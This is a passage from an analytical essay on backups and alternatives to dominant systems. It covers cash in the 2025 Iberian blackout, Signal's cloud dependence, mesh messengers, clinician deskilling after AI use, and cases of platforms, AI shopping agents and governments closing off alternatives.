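In the last case, users would pick the main system, since 84 is more than 70, and would never get to use the alternative. Neglect halves the benefit, so it is worth spending up to 5 on the maintenance and practice that make the alternative reliable.

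Users can rely on an alternative being rebuilt only if they have time to wait. If a social network declines over several years, programmers may be able to revive an abandoned competitor, but nobody can set up a cash system during a power cut, so a backup for emergencies has to be ready beforehand.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the main system turns bad. If the alternative costs 4 a year to maintain and would save 50 in that event, it is worth keeping when the chance is above 8% a year (4 divided by 50). But at 8% a year, there is a 43% chance of ten years without trouble, so such a decade is weak evidence that the alternative was a waste of money.

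### Backups that share a weakness

If two services are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime instead comes from a shared cause, such as a fault at a hosting company they both use, that cause alone stops both 0.1% of the time. Each service is also down separately 0.9% of the time, which adds an overlap of 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or more than nine hours a year.

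| Arrangement | Time with nothing working | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 1% | 88 |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| Three, with the same tenth shared | 0.100% | 8.8 |
| Two, with a twentieth of failures shared | 0.059% | 5.2 |

Adding a third service with the same weakness reduces downtime by less than an hour a year, while halving the share of failures that the services have in common reduces it by more than four hours. One backup that works completely differently can therefore be more useful than several that resemble the main system.

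### Cash in the Iberian blackout

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, leaving more than 50 million people without power. Half the peninsula had electricity again by late evening, but some places waited about 22 hours. Many card terminals, cash machines and phone payment services stopped working for hours and did not fully recover until the next morning.

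*Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, cites estimates that on the day of the blackout, card spending in shops fell by 41–42% in the affected areas, and online spending in Spain fell by about 54%. Those figures cover the whole day, including the normal morning before the blackout.

Banknotes still worked for anyone who had some and could find an open shop. But people could not easily get more, because cash machines need electricity, as card terminals do. In a 2024 survey, 39% of Spaniards said they kept a reserve of cash at home, and the rest had only what was in their wallets.

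Faella and Zamora-Pérez infer that people spent their cash reserves, because once cash machines were working again, withdrawals rose to about 40% above what their model predicted. This is plausible, but they have no direct count of cash payments during the blackout. Total consumption in Spain fell by an estimated 34% that day, so cash did not replace all the lost spending. Some of that spending would have been lost anyway, since transport had broken down and many shops had no lights.

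The study also estimates how much extra cash people withdrew in three other crises. It compares actual demand with a forecast based on earlier patterns and, where possible, on data from countries that the crisis had not affected.

| Crisis | Estimated extra demand for cash |
|---|---|
| Start of the Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 | €19.5 billion across the euro area in 90 days |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 36% more than expected in five nearby countries in the first month |
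| Greek debt crisis, 2014–15 | €11.2 billion in six months |

These figures show that frightened people want cash, but they are weak evidence that cash keeps an economy running. During the pandemic people hoarded more banknotes while using fewer of them in shops. Greece is a better example. When the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals in summer 2015, people who already had banknotes could still spend them. But heavy withdrawals drain banks of money, so households that protect themselves this way can make a banking crisis worse for everyone else.

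### Signal and the Amazon outage

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is run by a non-profit organisation that is independent of the big technology companies, but it relies on their servers. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted dozens of large services. Chan (2025), in *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, reported that Amazon began to recover after about three hours. Signal's users could not send or receive messages for more than an hour, and service returned to normal after an hour and a half, according to heise online's *No realistic alternative*.

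Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, said Signal had no realistic alternative. Voice and video calls need computers close to users all over the world, and such a network costs billions of dollars. heise online contrasts Signal with Threema, a much smaller messenger that says it needs only two servers, both in Switzerland. Independence is evidently easier for a small service than for one that offers fast calls worldwide.

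In a note attached to a US senator's post about the outage, critics blamed many of the services that failed, rather than Amazon, because they had relied on a single Amazon region (The National, 2025). Using several regions removes one common cause of failure, but a service still depends on Amazon's software and on Amazon's willingness to keep it as a customer.

### Where decentralised networks are hosted

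Mastodon's servers have thousands of owners, but many of them rent machines from the same companies. In January 2024 the blogger benjojo found that the German company Hetzner hosted servers with more than 51% of the users of Mastodon and the networks connected to it. Hetzner was still the largest host when the count excluded mastodon.social, the biggest server.

The concentration looks lower when researchers count servers instead of users. Around April 2025, Rob Ricci found that Hetzner hosted only 14% of 2,650 servers. But 24% were behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and protects the sites from attack. W3Techs' *Distribution of web servers among websites that use Mastodon* (2026) gives Cloudflare a share of 44.5% in July 2026, but it surveyed a different set of sites, so the two figures do not show a trend.

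Cloudflare also makes it easier to do without a hosting company. benjojo found that about 30% of the servers behind it seemed to run on home broadband connections. Their owners avoid depending on Hetzner, but a fault at Cloudflare could make all of these servers unreachable.

When Hetzner had an outage on 25 February 2026, mastodon.social reported the problem at 21:08 and had its services back about eight minutes later, according to Pingoru's *mastodon.social incident* (2026), a copy of the server's status log. People on servers hosted elsewhere should have been able to keep talking to each other in the meantime. If Hetzner failed completely for a day, about half the network's users might lose access, by benjojo's count, but the other half could still use it. Signal's users had no fallback within Signal.

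Bluesky had a longer disruption in April 2026, when attackers flooded it with traffic. Bluesky (2026) reported intermittent problems with feeds, notifications, threads and search. TechCrunch's *Bluesky confirms DDoS attack is cause of continued app outages* noted that Blacksky, which runs its own infrastructure on the same protocol, was still working. This is good evidence that the protocol can provide resilience, but Blacksky is so small that few people benefited directly.

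An attack also differs from an accident because the attacker chooses the target. Blacksky may have escaped because nobody was trying to bring it down. If most Bluesky users moved there during an attack, the attackers could follow them, and Blacksky, as a small organisation, would probably have less money to defend itself.

Some blockchains depend heavily on a few hosting networks. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) found that the computers running Solana, Avalanche and Stellar were markedly more concentrated in a few such networks than those running several other blockchains. Filecoin's computers were less concentrated, partly because its users make little use of large hosting companies.

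### Messages without the internet

Signal, Mastodon and Bluesky stop working wherever a government shuts down the internet. A *mesh messenger* can still work, because it sends messages directly between nearby phones, usually by Bluetooth. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) describes Bitchat, released in July 2025, which passes a message from phone to phone much as a disease spreads. Protesters in Nepal were using it within months.

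People in Uganda downloaded Bitchat in large numbers when their government cut off the internet before the January 2026 election. Downloads of a similar app, Noghteha, rose sharply during Iran's shutdown that month. A Ugandan task force reportedly claimed to have blocked Bitchat's Bluetooth connections, but *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) found neither technical details nor independent confirmation. Downloads are a poor measure of resilience because they do not show how many messages arrived, how far they travelled or how long the network lasted.

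A rough calculation shows why a mesh might work in one place and not another. If Bluetooth reaches 30 metres, each phone covers about 2,800 square metres. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 28 people are in range. If 2% of them have the app, a user has on average 0.6 other users in range, so most messages wait until somebody carries a phone close enough to another user. In a protest with one person for every ten square metres, the same 2% gives each user almost six others in range.

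In a standard model of randomly scattered phones, messages can cross a large area without anyone moving once each phone has, on average, about 4.5 others in range. The protest passes that threshold, but the district would reach it only if about 16% of people there had the app. A mesh messenger can therefore be useful even if only a tiny share of the country uses it, as long as its users are close together.

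Users may also get less protection than they expect. Neither Noghteha nor Bitchat had undergone an independent security audit, and *FoSAM* (2026) notes that researchers have shown that Bridgefy, an older mesh app, is insecure. An insecure app may be good enough for telling relatives you are safe, but dangerous for organising a protest. When the internet is down, Briar, another messenger, relays messages only over direct connections, which limits its reach.

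### Doctors working without AI

A hospital that uses AI can fall back on its doctors only if they can still do the work unaided. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations before and after its introduction.

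Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the result remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully, though the researchers did not know how long each inspection took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination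 did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If the software helped and only unaided work had suffered, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. A change in the patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% may be due to chance.

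In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
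| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. The results don't rule out a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors, but the trial found no positive evidence of lasting harm.

The Polish study tested doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. An outage would affect doctors who had been using AI the day before, so the Polish study is closer to an emergency. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would reconcile the results.

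The Polish doctors also did almost half of their later examinations without AI, so they can't have been badly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people become less motivated and attentive when they are used to having help. If that is right, regular days without AI may not be enough to keep a human fallback reliable. Hospitals would also have to measure how well doctors perform on those days.

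There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses more reassuring results from a single centre, where unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. But that study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time.

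### People who never learn the skill

A bigger risk may come when experienced staff retire and their replacements have always had AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several experiments. High-school students with unrestricted AI help did better than a comparison group in mathematics practice but worse when they later worked alone. An AI tutor designed to guide students rather than just give answers avoided most of this harm. Programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. But another experiment found neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting benefit.

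*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for more help when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse after the help stopped, though some may have asked because they were already struggling. These experiments are short and mostly test learning, so they cannot show how fast experts lose their skills. But they suggest that an organisation should not expect people to learn a skill just by watching AI use it.

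Staff numbers matter as well. If AI lets 25 clerks do the work of 100, and the organisation dismisses the other 75, the remaining clerks can handle only a quarter of the normal work during an outage, even if their skills are perfect. A realistic plan would specify which quarter of the work to do first.

### Paying for a backup that few people use

Suppose a backup is worth €10 a year to each of 1,000 people and costs €6,000 a year to maintain. They would all gain if each paid €6. But people who don't pay may still be able to use it in an emergency, so many will let others pay. If only the 50 people who use it every day pay, each must pay €120, and the backup may close even though it is worth more than it costs.

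Cash partly avoids this problem because people can hold their own reserve. Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities recommend about €70 to €100 per household member, or enough for 72 hours of essential spending. At 2% interest, keeping €100 in a drawer costs €2 a year. But the household also needs banks that supply cash and shops that accept it. Those services get more expensive per payment as fewer people use them. Faella and Zamora-Pérez call cash a "spare tire" for the payment system and argue that each person's reserve also benefits others when electronic payments fail.

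Governments can make businesses carry some of the cost of maintaining an alternative. Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay shops in cash in October 2024, and Sweden requires its largest banks to provide cash services. Such laws keep cash available without making customers use it, but shops and banks will probably recover the cost from all their customers. The laws also don't guarantee that a shop can open its electronic till in a blackout. A rule meant for emergencies would also need to cover equipment and staff training.

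Public money can also pay for maintenance directly. Mastodon's *trunk tidbits april 2026* (2026) credits funding from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency for work on a tool that lets servers share lists of blocked sites. Public funding spreads the cost among taxpayers, including people who may need Mastodon only if another network fails. It also makes the work depend on a government's budget, so to survive a change of policy, a project needs other donors or enough savings to last until it finds them.

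## Case reports of operators giving way or closing access

When an operator announces harsher terms, loses users and then backs down, a case report can establish the order of events, the reasons people gave, and whether the departures could plausibly have changed the operator's mind. Case reports are a poor guide to how often leaving works, and looking only at cases where the operator conceded would make them less reliable still.

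### Redis and the cost of losing contributors

Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's working memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. The company that owns it, also called Redis, said in 2018 that the software would always keep its permissive open-source licence, which let anyone use, change and sell it. But cloud companies were making money by selling Redis as a service, and on 20 March 2024 the company adopted licences that restrict this. Eight days later, a group of contributors backed by their employers launched Valkey, a fork of a version that the old licence still covered.

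Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted the people who made at least five changes to the code. In the year before the new licence, 12 outsiders made 54% of all changes to Redis, and six employees made 28%, although the employees' changes were much larger. In the six months after it, no outsider made five or more changes. Valkey had 29 contributors from 10 companies in its first six months, and 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

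Redis also lost free publicity. According to Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025), Linux distributions, through which many developers get their software, replaced it with Valkey. On 1 May 2025 the company added an open-source licence, the AGPL. This was only a partial retreat because the AGPL, unlike the original licence, requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish their changes.

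Trollope (2025), the company's chief executive, says in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the 2024 change "achieved our goal" because Amazon and Google now maintain their own fork, but that it damaged relations with the Redis community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and rejoined the company in late 2024, writes on his blog, antirez, that colleagues had long been arguing for the AGPL and that he thought the community had never accepted the 2024 licence. Neither man credits Valkey with the return to an open source licence, but executives like to present a retreat as a success, and the community's disapproval would have mattered less if its members had had no alternative to switch to.

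Foster's two other cases allow a rough comparison. Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies use on their own data, and Terraform is a tool for managing cloud computers.

| Project | New licence | Lasting fork | Changes by regular outside contributors in the year before | Return to open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, after 8 days | 54% | After 13 months |
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, after 68 days | 1% | After almost 43 months |
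| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, after 15 days | 1% | Not in the first year |

Redis, which had the most outside help to lose, took the least time to return to an open-source licence. This fits the idea that losing contributors puts more pressure on a company than a fork alone, but three cases can't prove it. Elasticsearch's return in August 2024 may also have made it easier for Redis to follow. Foster cites an analyst who found no evidence that restrictive licences had improved companies' financial results, so Redis may have given up little by going back.

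A right to copy the code is also of limited use unless people agree on which copy to use. *Search and Increasing Returns, or, No One Makes You Push to Github* (2026) observes that programmers can host their code almost anywhere, but most of it ends up on GitHub because people go where others already are and search engines send them there. Valkey had the backing of the Linux Foundation, several large employers and the Linux distributions from early on, which probably worried Redis much more than ten competing forks would have.

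### Unity's fee per installation

Unity makes a game engine, the software developers use to build games. On 12 September 2023 it announced that it would charge up to 20 cents each time someone installed a game that had passed certain revenue and installation thresholds. The fee would also have covered new installations of games already on sale. Developers had no right to copy Unity's engine, but they could use Godot, a free open-source one.

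Ten days later Unity limited the fee to games made with its next major version and capped it at 2.5% of a game's revenue. In September 2024 a new chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, cancelled it for games. He also raised the prices of Unity's two main paid subscriptions by 8% and 25%.

Nobody has a full count of the developers who moved to Godot. The studio Mega Crit rebuilt its next game, *Slay the Spire 2*, in Godot, and Re-Logic, the maker of *Terraria*, gave Godot $100,000. In the GMTK Game Jam, a large annual contest to make a game in a few days, Godot's share of entries rose from 19% in July 2023 to 37% in August 2024. Most entrants in such contests pay Unity nothing, but some will run studios in a few years.

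Unity's first retreat was more likely a response to developers' fury at a charge they had not agreed to, and to some mobile studios switching off Unity's advertising in their games, which cost the company money immediately. The threat of people leaving doesn't seem to explain it. Switching engines is enormously costly for a studio that has already built its game on Unity, so by the leaving condition Unity could have squeezed existing games and treated new projects gently. Instead, it treated existing games gently and squeezed new projects. Fear of losing new projects better explains the 2024 cancellation, though many studios could have gone to Unreal, a commercial engine, so Godot was only part of the threat.

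### WhatsApp waits and Reddit refuses

In January 2021 WhatsApp, owned by Facebook (now Meta), told users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access. The changes mainly concerned messages to businesses, but many people thought Facebook was about to read their private chats. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Signal had about 7.5 million installs between 6 and 10 January, 43 times as many as in the previous week. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline by three months. It introduced the terms in May but soon dropped its plan to restrict the accounts of people who had not accepted them.

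Even if each installation had been a different person leaving WhatsApp for good, WhatsApp would have lost less than 0.4% of its about two billion users. Many of these people probably kept both apps, since their contacts were still on WhatsApp. Regulators may have mattered as much as Signal did. Turkey's competition authority opened an investigation on 11 January and ordered WhatsApp to suspend the new terms there. Signal also struggled with its sudden popularity and had a long outage on the day WhatsApp announced the delay. It is not strictly a decentralised alternative either, since one organisation runs it.

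Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, held out against a much more organised protest. In 2023 it began charging outside apps for access to its programming interface, which they use to fetch posts. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, said the price was $12,000 for 50 million requests. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year.

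More than 8,000 Reddit communities closed to visitors for two days in June. The company's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told staff that the protest would pass and had not significantly affected revenue. Reddit warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their communities closed. It exempted moderators' tools and some non-commercial apps for disabled users from the charges but kept them for other apps, and Apollo shut down at the end of the month. Lemmy, a federated network that works much like Reddit, gained tens of thousands of users that summer, while Reddit had more than 50 million daily users.

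The protesters had little financial leverage. People who used outside apps mostly saw none of Reddit's advertisements, and the company may even have benefited from losing its most demanding moderators, as Hirschman's lazy monopolist would. Reddit had another reason to close free access. It wanted AI companies to pay for the posts they were using to train their models, and it could hardly sell posts that anyone could download for free.

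### X closes Nitter

Nitter was an open-source program that let people read posts on X without an account. A reader could replace "x.com" in a link with the address of a site that ran Nitter and see the same post without visiting X. This is adversarial interoperability, like the bot that Facebook once offered to Myspace users. Privacy Guides' *X.com Sends Privacy Frontend Nitter a Cease and Desist* (2026) quotes Nitter's developer as saying that the program had millions of users and that 114 public sites ran it at its peak.

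On 24 August 2026 X sent legal letters to Nitter and to Xcancel, the best-known site based on it. The Next Web's *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters* reports that Nitter had until 5 p.m. the next day to shut down. Both sites closed. Masnick (2026), in *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel*, describes the effect on journalists and researchers who used the tools to follow events on X, and on Wikipedia articles that relied on Nitter links. X accused Nitter of scraping its data and cited a Texas law against harmful access to computers, as well as federal trademark law. Masnick considers the legal arguments baseless, but no court has ruled on them, and he sits on Bluesky's board.

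Nitter's code is still online and anyone can copy it, but a copy is useless if X stops supplying posts. Running Nitter on many independent sites did not help much, since they all depended on the company they were meant to bypass. X also had no commercial reason to compromise, because people who read posts through Nitter brought it no visits or advertising income.

### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

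The AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. When the assistant entered anyway, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The assistant did not send the short piece of text that would have identified it to Amazon as an AI agent and made it easy to block.

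Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon's site, but an appeals court put her order on hold and threw it out on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that Perplexity's assistant takes pictures of the page on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but do not contact Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore held that it was probably the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

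The court limited its decision to these facts and these two laws, and said that Amazon could still control access through the terms its customers accept. Amazon tried again in September, but the court left the ruling in place. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September, which now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined a request to stop it from shopping on Amazon.

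So American hacking law probably doesn't stop a person from sending an AI agent into her own account, at least in the western states this court covers. It is undecided whether Amazon may forbid this by contract. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the agent ran on the shopper's own machine. That would limit how far the ruling could help a service like Nitter, whose servers fetched the posts. The same court had earlier held Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after being told to stop.

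The two sides also disagree about motive. Amazon says it wants agents to identify themselves, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. Both accounts could be true, and Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. An agent that ignores advertisements also threatens Amazon's income, even if the shopper buys just as much.

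Neither Comet nor Muse is decentralised, since a company controls each of them. But the court's reasoning should apply at least as well to an open-weight model running on a home computer, which would receive no instructions from a vendor's servers.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Users objected, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o. The company later said some users had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On 29 January 2026 it announced it would retire the model after all, and did so two weeks later.

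*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 X posts with the campaign's hashtag, collected from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives, but 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Other chatbots were easy to find, but these people wanted a particular model, and OpenAI had never published its weights. Programmers could still use a fixed version from November 2024, but OpenAI offered no fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had known.

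The campaigners averaged almost ten posts per account and won six more months of access to GPT-4o. Wu's sample leaves out people who switched to another product or were glad to see the model go, and it cannot show how many people cancelled their subscriptions. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is right, keeping the model would have used computing power and staff time for a very small share of the company's users. Users of an open-weight model could have kept running it at their own expense, without anyone's permission.

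### What the concessions had in common

Four features might explain why some operators gave way: a legal right to copy the product, ease of switching, customers who mattered to the operator's revenue, and an alternative that people could already use.

| Operator | Right to copy | Low switching cost | Customers who matter | Alternative ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, as contributors and distributors | Within days | Partial return to open source |
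| Unity | No | Only for new games | Yes | For many games | Fee cancelled, subscriptions dearer |
| WhatsApp | No | To install, but not to bring contacts | Few of those who left | Yes, but overloaded | Three-month delay |
| Reddit | No | No | Few | Barely | Charges kept, with exemptions |
| X | Nitter's code, but not the posts | Yes | No | Only with X's data | Access closed |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
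| OpenAI | No | To a rival, but not to an equal | Few | No equivalent | Six-month reprieve |

Both lasting reversals were by companies that risked losing people whose money or labour they depended on. Reddit and X had little to lose and kept to their decisions. WhatsApp and OpenAI gave their users more time, a much smaller concession than changing their plans. These cases fit the earlier calculation that departures restrain an operator only if it loses more from them than it gains from the harsher terms.

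Amazon is a partial exception. Its revenue depends heavily on its shoppers, which seems to be why it is fighting to keep them on its own pages. An operator with customers worth keeping may therefore stop them from leaving if it can, and improve its terms if it can't.

Unity gave way even though its users had no right to copy its software, but such a right matters more when the operator refuses. If Redis had never gone back to open source, Valkey's users would still have had a working database, whereas GPT-4o's supporters had no copy of the model to use once OpenAI decided to withdraw it. A copy only helps if it works without the operator, as a database or a set of model weights does and a program for reading X does not.

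Seven cases are far too few to show which feature matters most. Even if each feature were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and most have no example here. Several entries in the table are also judgements, and someone who knows how a case ended may judge the alternative strong if the operator gave way and weak if it did not.

Selective reporting could mislead even more. Suppose 100 operators worsen their terms and 10 later back down. If journalists write about eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, eight of the 17 reports will be about concessions. A reader would think that leaving works almost half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

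A fairer sample would include every operator that worsened its terms and track what happened next. Foster comes closest for software licences. Companies had moved about 18 projects to restrictive licences since 2018, and she found only five lasting forks, all prompted by three companies' decisions. Most of these changes therefore produced no lasting fork, let alone a retreat. But even a complete list of announced changes would omit companies that considered harsher terms and dropped the idea because they expected people to leave. An alternative works best in these cases, but usually only the company's own staff know about them.

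## Case reports of government coercion

X could close Nitter only because Nitter depended on X's data. A government has more ways to stop an alternative. It can prosecute developers, pressure app stores and hosting companies, block a service on the network, or punish people for using it.

| Where a government applies pressure | What a decentralised design protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
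| Developers | Software that runs without them | The developers, and later repairs and updates |
| App stores and hosts | Copies people have installed, and servers elsewhere | New installations and updates |
| Network access | Servers the government has not blocked | Everyone whose internet provider obeys the government |
| Users | Records that no single company holds | People the authorities identify in other ways, and businesses that have to obey the law |

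### Tornado Cash and its developers

Anyone can follow a payment on Ethereum from one account to the next. Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, which hides the link between the sending and receiving accounts. People pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw the same sum to a new account, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The pools are programs on the blockchain, and in 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the main ones.

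In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was close to the total that had ever passed through the mixer's pools, legal or not, but thieves had certainly used them. GitHub took down the code, and the issuer of the digital dollar USDC froze its tokens in the pools. According to the analysis firm Chainalysis, deposits fell by about two-thirds in a month.

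The Tornado Cash pools kept working even though many of the companies that help assemble Ethereum's blocks refused to include their transactions. At the peak in November 2022, nearly four-fifths of new blocks came through services that excluded these transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a transaction that only a fifth of blocks will accept waits about a minute on average. Almost everyone who assembles blocks would have to refuse a transaction to keep it out permanently.

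Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block the property of foreigners, and the court held that a program nobody can own, control or withhold from others is not property. The ruling depended on the fact that no single party could alter Tornado Cash's pools. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

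It helped the people who wrote the code much less. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions, and in 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for money laundering. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on both. They argue that Storm and his colleagues ran the website most people used and made money from it while knowing about the stolen funds. Storm argues that he had no control over the pools.

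Courts have had less trouble with mixers that hold their customers' money. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of Bitcoin Fog. Such a service depends on its operator, whereas the Tornado Cash pools would keep running even if all their developers were in prison. The risk of prison may still deter other programmers from building something similar.

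### App stores and the right to install

ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Apple removed it from the App Store on 2 October 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that it do so. Officials said the app endangered officers, and Apple gave safety as its reason. No court had ordered the removal. The developer, Joshua Aaron, sued the officials that December, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple.

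People who already had ICEBlock could keep it, but nobody else could install it from Apple's store. One developer ran ICEBlock, so it was not a decentralised alternative, but apps for Mastodon and mesh messengers also reach most iPhones through Apple's store. So a network can have thousands of independent servers and still depend on one company for the app that connects people to them.

Android phones have been more open. Their owners can install apps from outside Google's store, including from F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free and open-source software. In August 2025 Google announced that Google-certified Android phones would only install apps from developers who had verified their identity with the company. The requirement would start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and extend to other countries from 2027. Google said it had found over 50 times more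 malware in apps from the open internet than in its own store.

F-Droid objected that it could not make volunteers register with Google, and could not register their apps for them without taking over the apps' identities. It said the registration requirement would end the project. Google later promised that experienced users could still install unregistered apps after warnings and a waiting period. That would keep F-Droid available to people who already want it. Others may never complete those steps, since many people don't change even simple settings.

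Google's rule is a company policy, not a government one, and it may well stop some fraud. But it also creates a single register of approved developers. A government that wanted to remove an app could then ask Google to withdraw the developer's approval, instead of having to pursue the developer and every site that offered a copy.

### Russia and Max

Russia blocked Signal in August 2024 and began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a year later, saying criminals used them for fraud and terrorism. From September 2025 it required new phones to come with Max, a messenger made by the Russian social media company VK. Ynetnews' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) described WhatsApp and Telegram as blocked by June 2026. The main mobile carriers then stopped charging for data used by Max, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers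 Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

The campaign worked, at least by the usual measures. In June 2026, 86.2 million people over 12 opened Max at least once, according to figures from the research company Mediascope cited by Проскура (2026) in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*. That is more than opened Telegram, and probably about 70% of that age group. The same month, Антipov (2026), in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, reported that the two foreign apps had lost nearly half their audience.

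Monthly reach can overstate how much people use Max, because it counts someone who opens the app once to read a message from a school the same as someone who uses it all day. Ynetnews describes people using several phones and apps. In Вечерняя Казань's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров* (2026), a deputy head of Tatarstan's digital ministry admitted that Max's popularity resulted from the restrictions, but added that so many people would not use the app if it were thoroughly inconvenient.

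The Russian technology site CNews reported in July that interest in messengers little known in Russia had grown by a quarter in three months. In October, CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocks began. These increases do not restore the situation before the blocks, but they suggest that people still want alternatives to Max.

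Russia's government made everyone's existing apps worse at the same time, so people did not have to switch before their friends did. This resembles the nationwide TikTok ban that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about. Brazil's suspension of X had a similar effect on a small scale.

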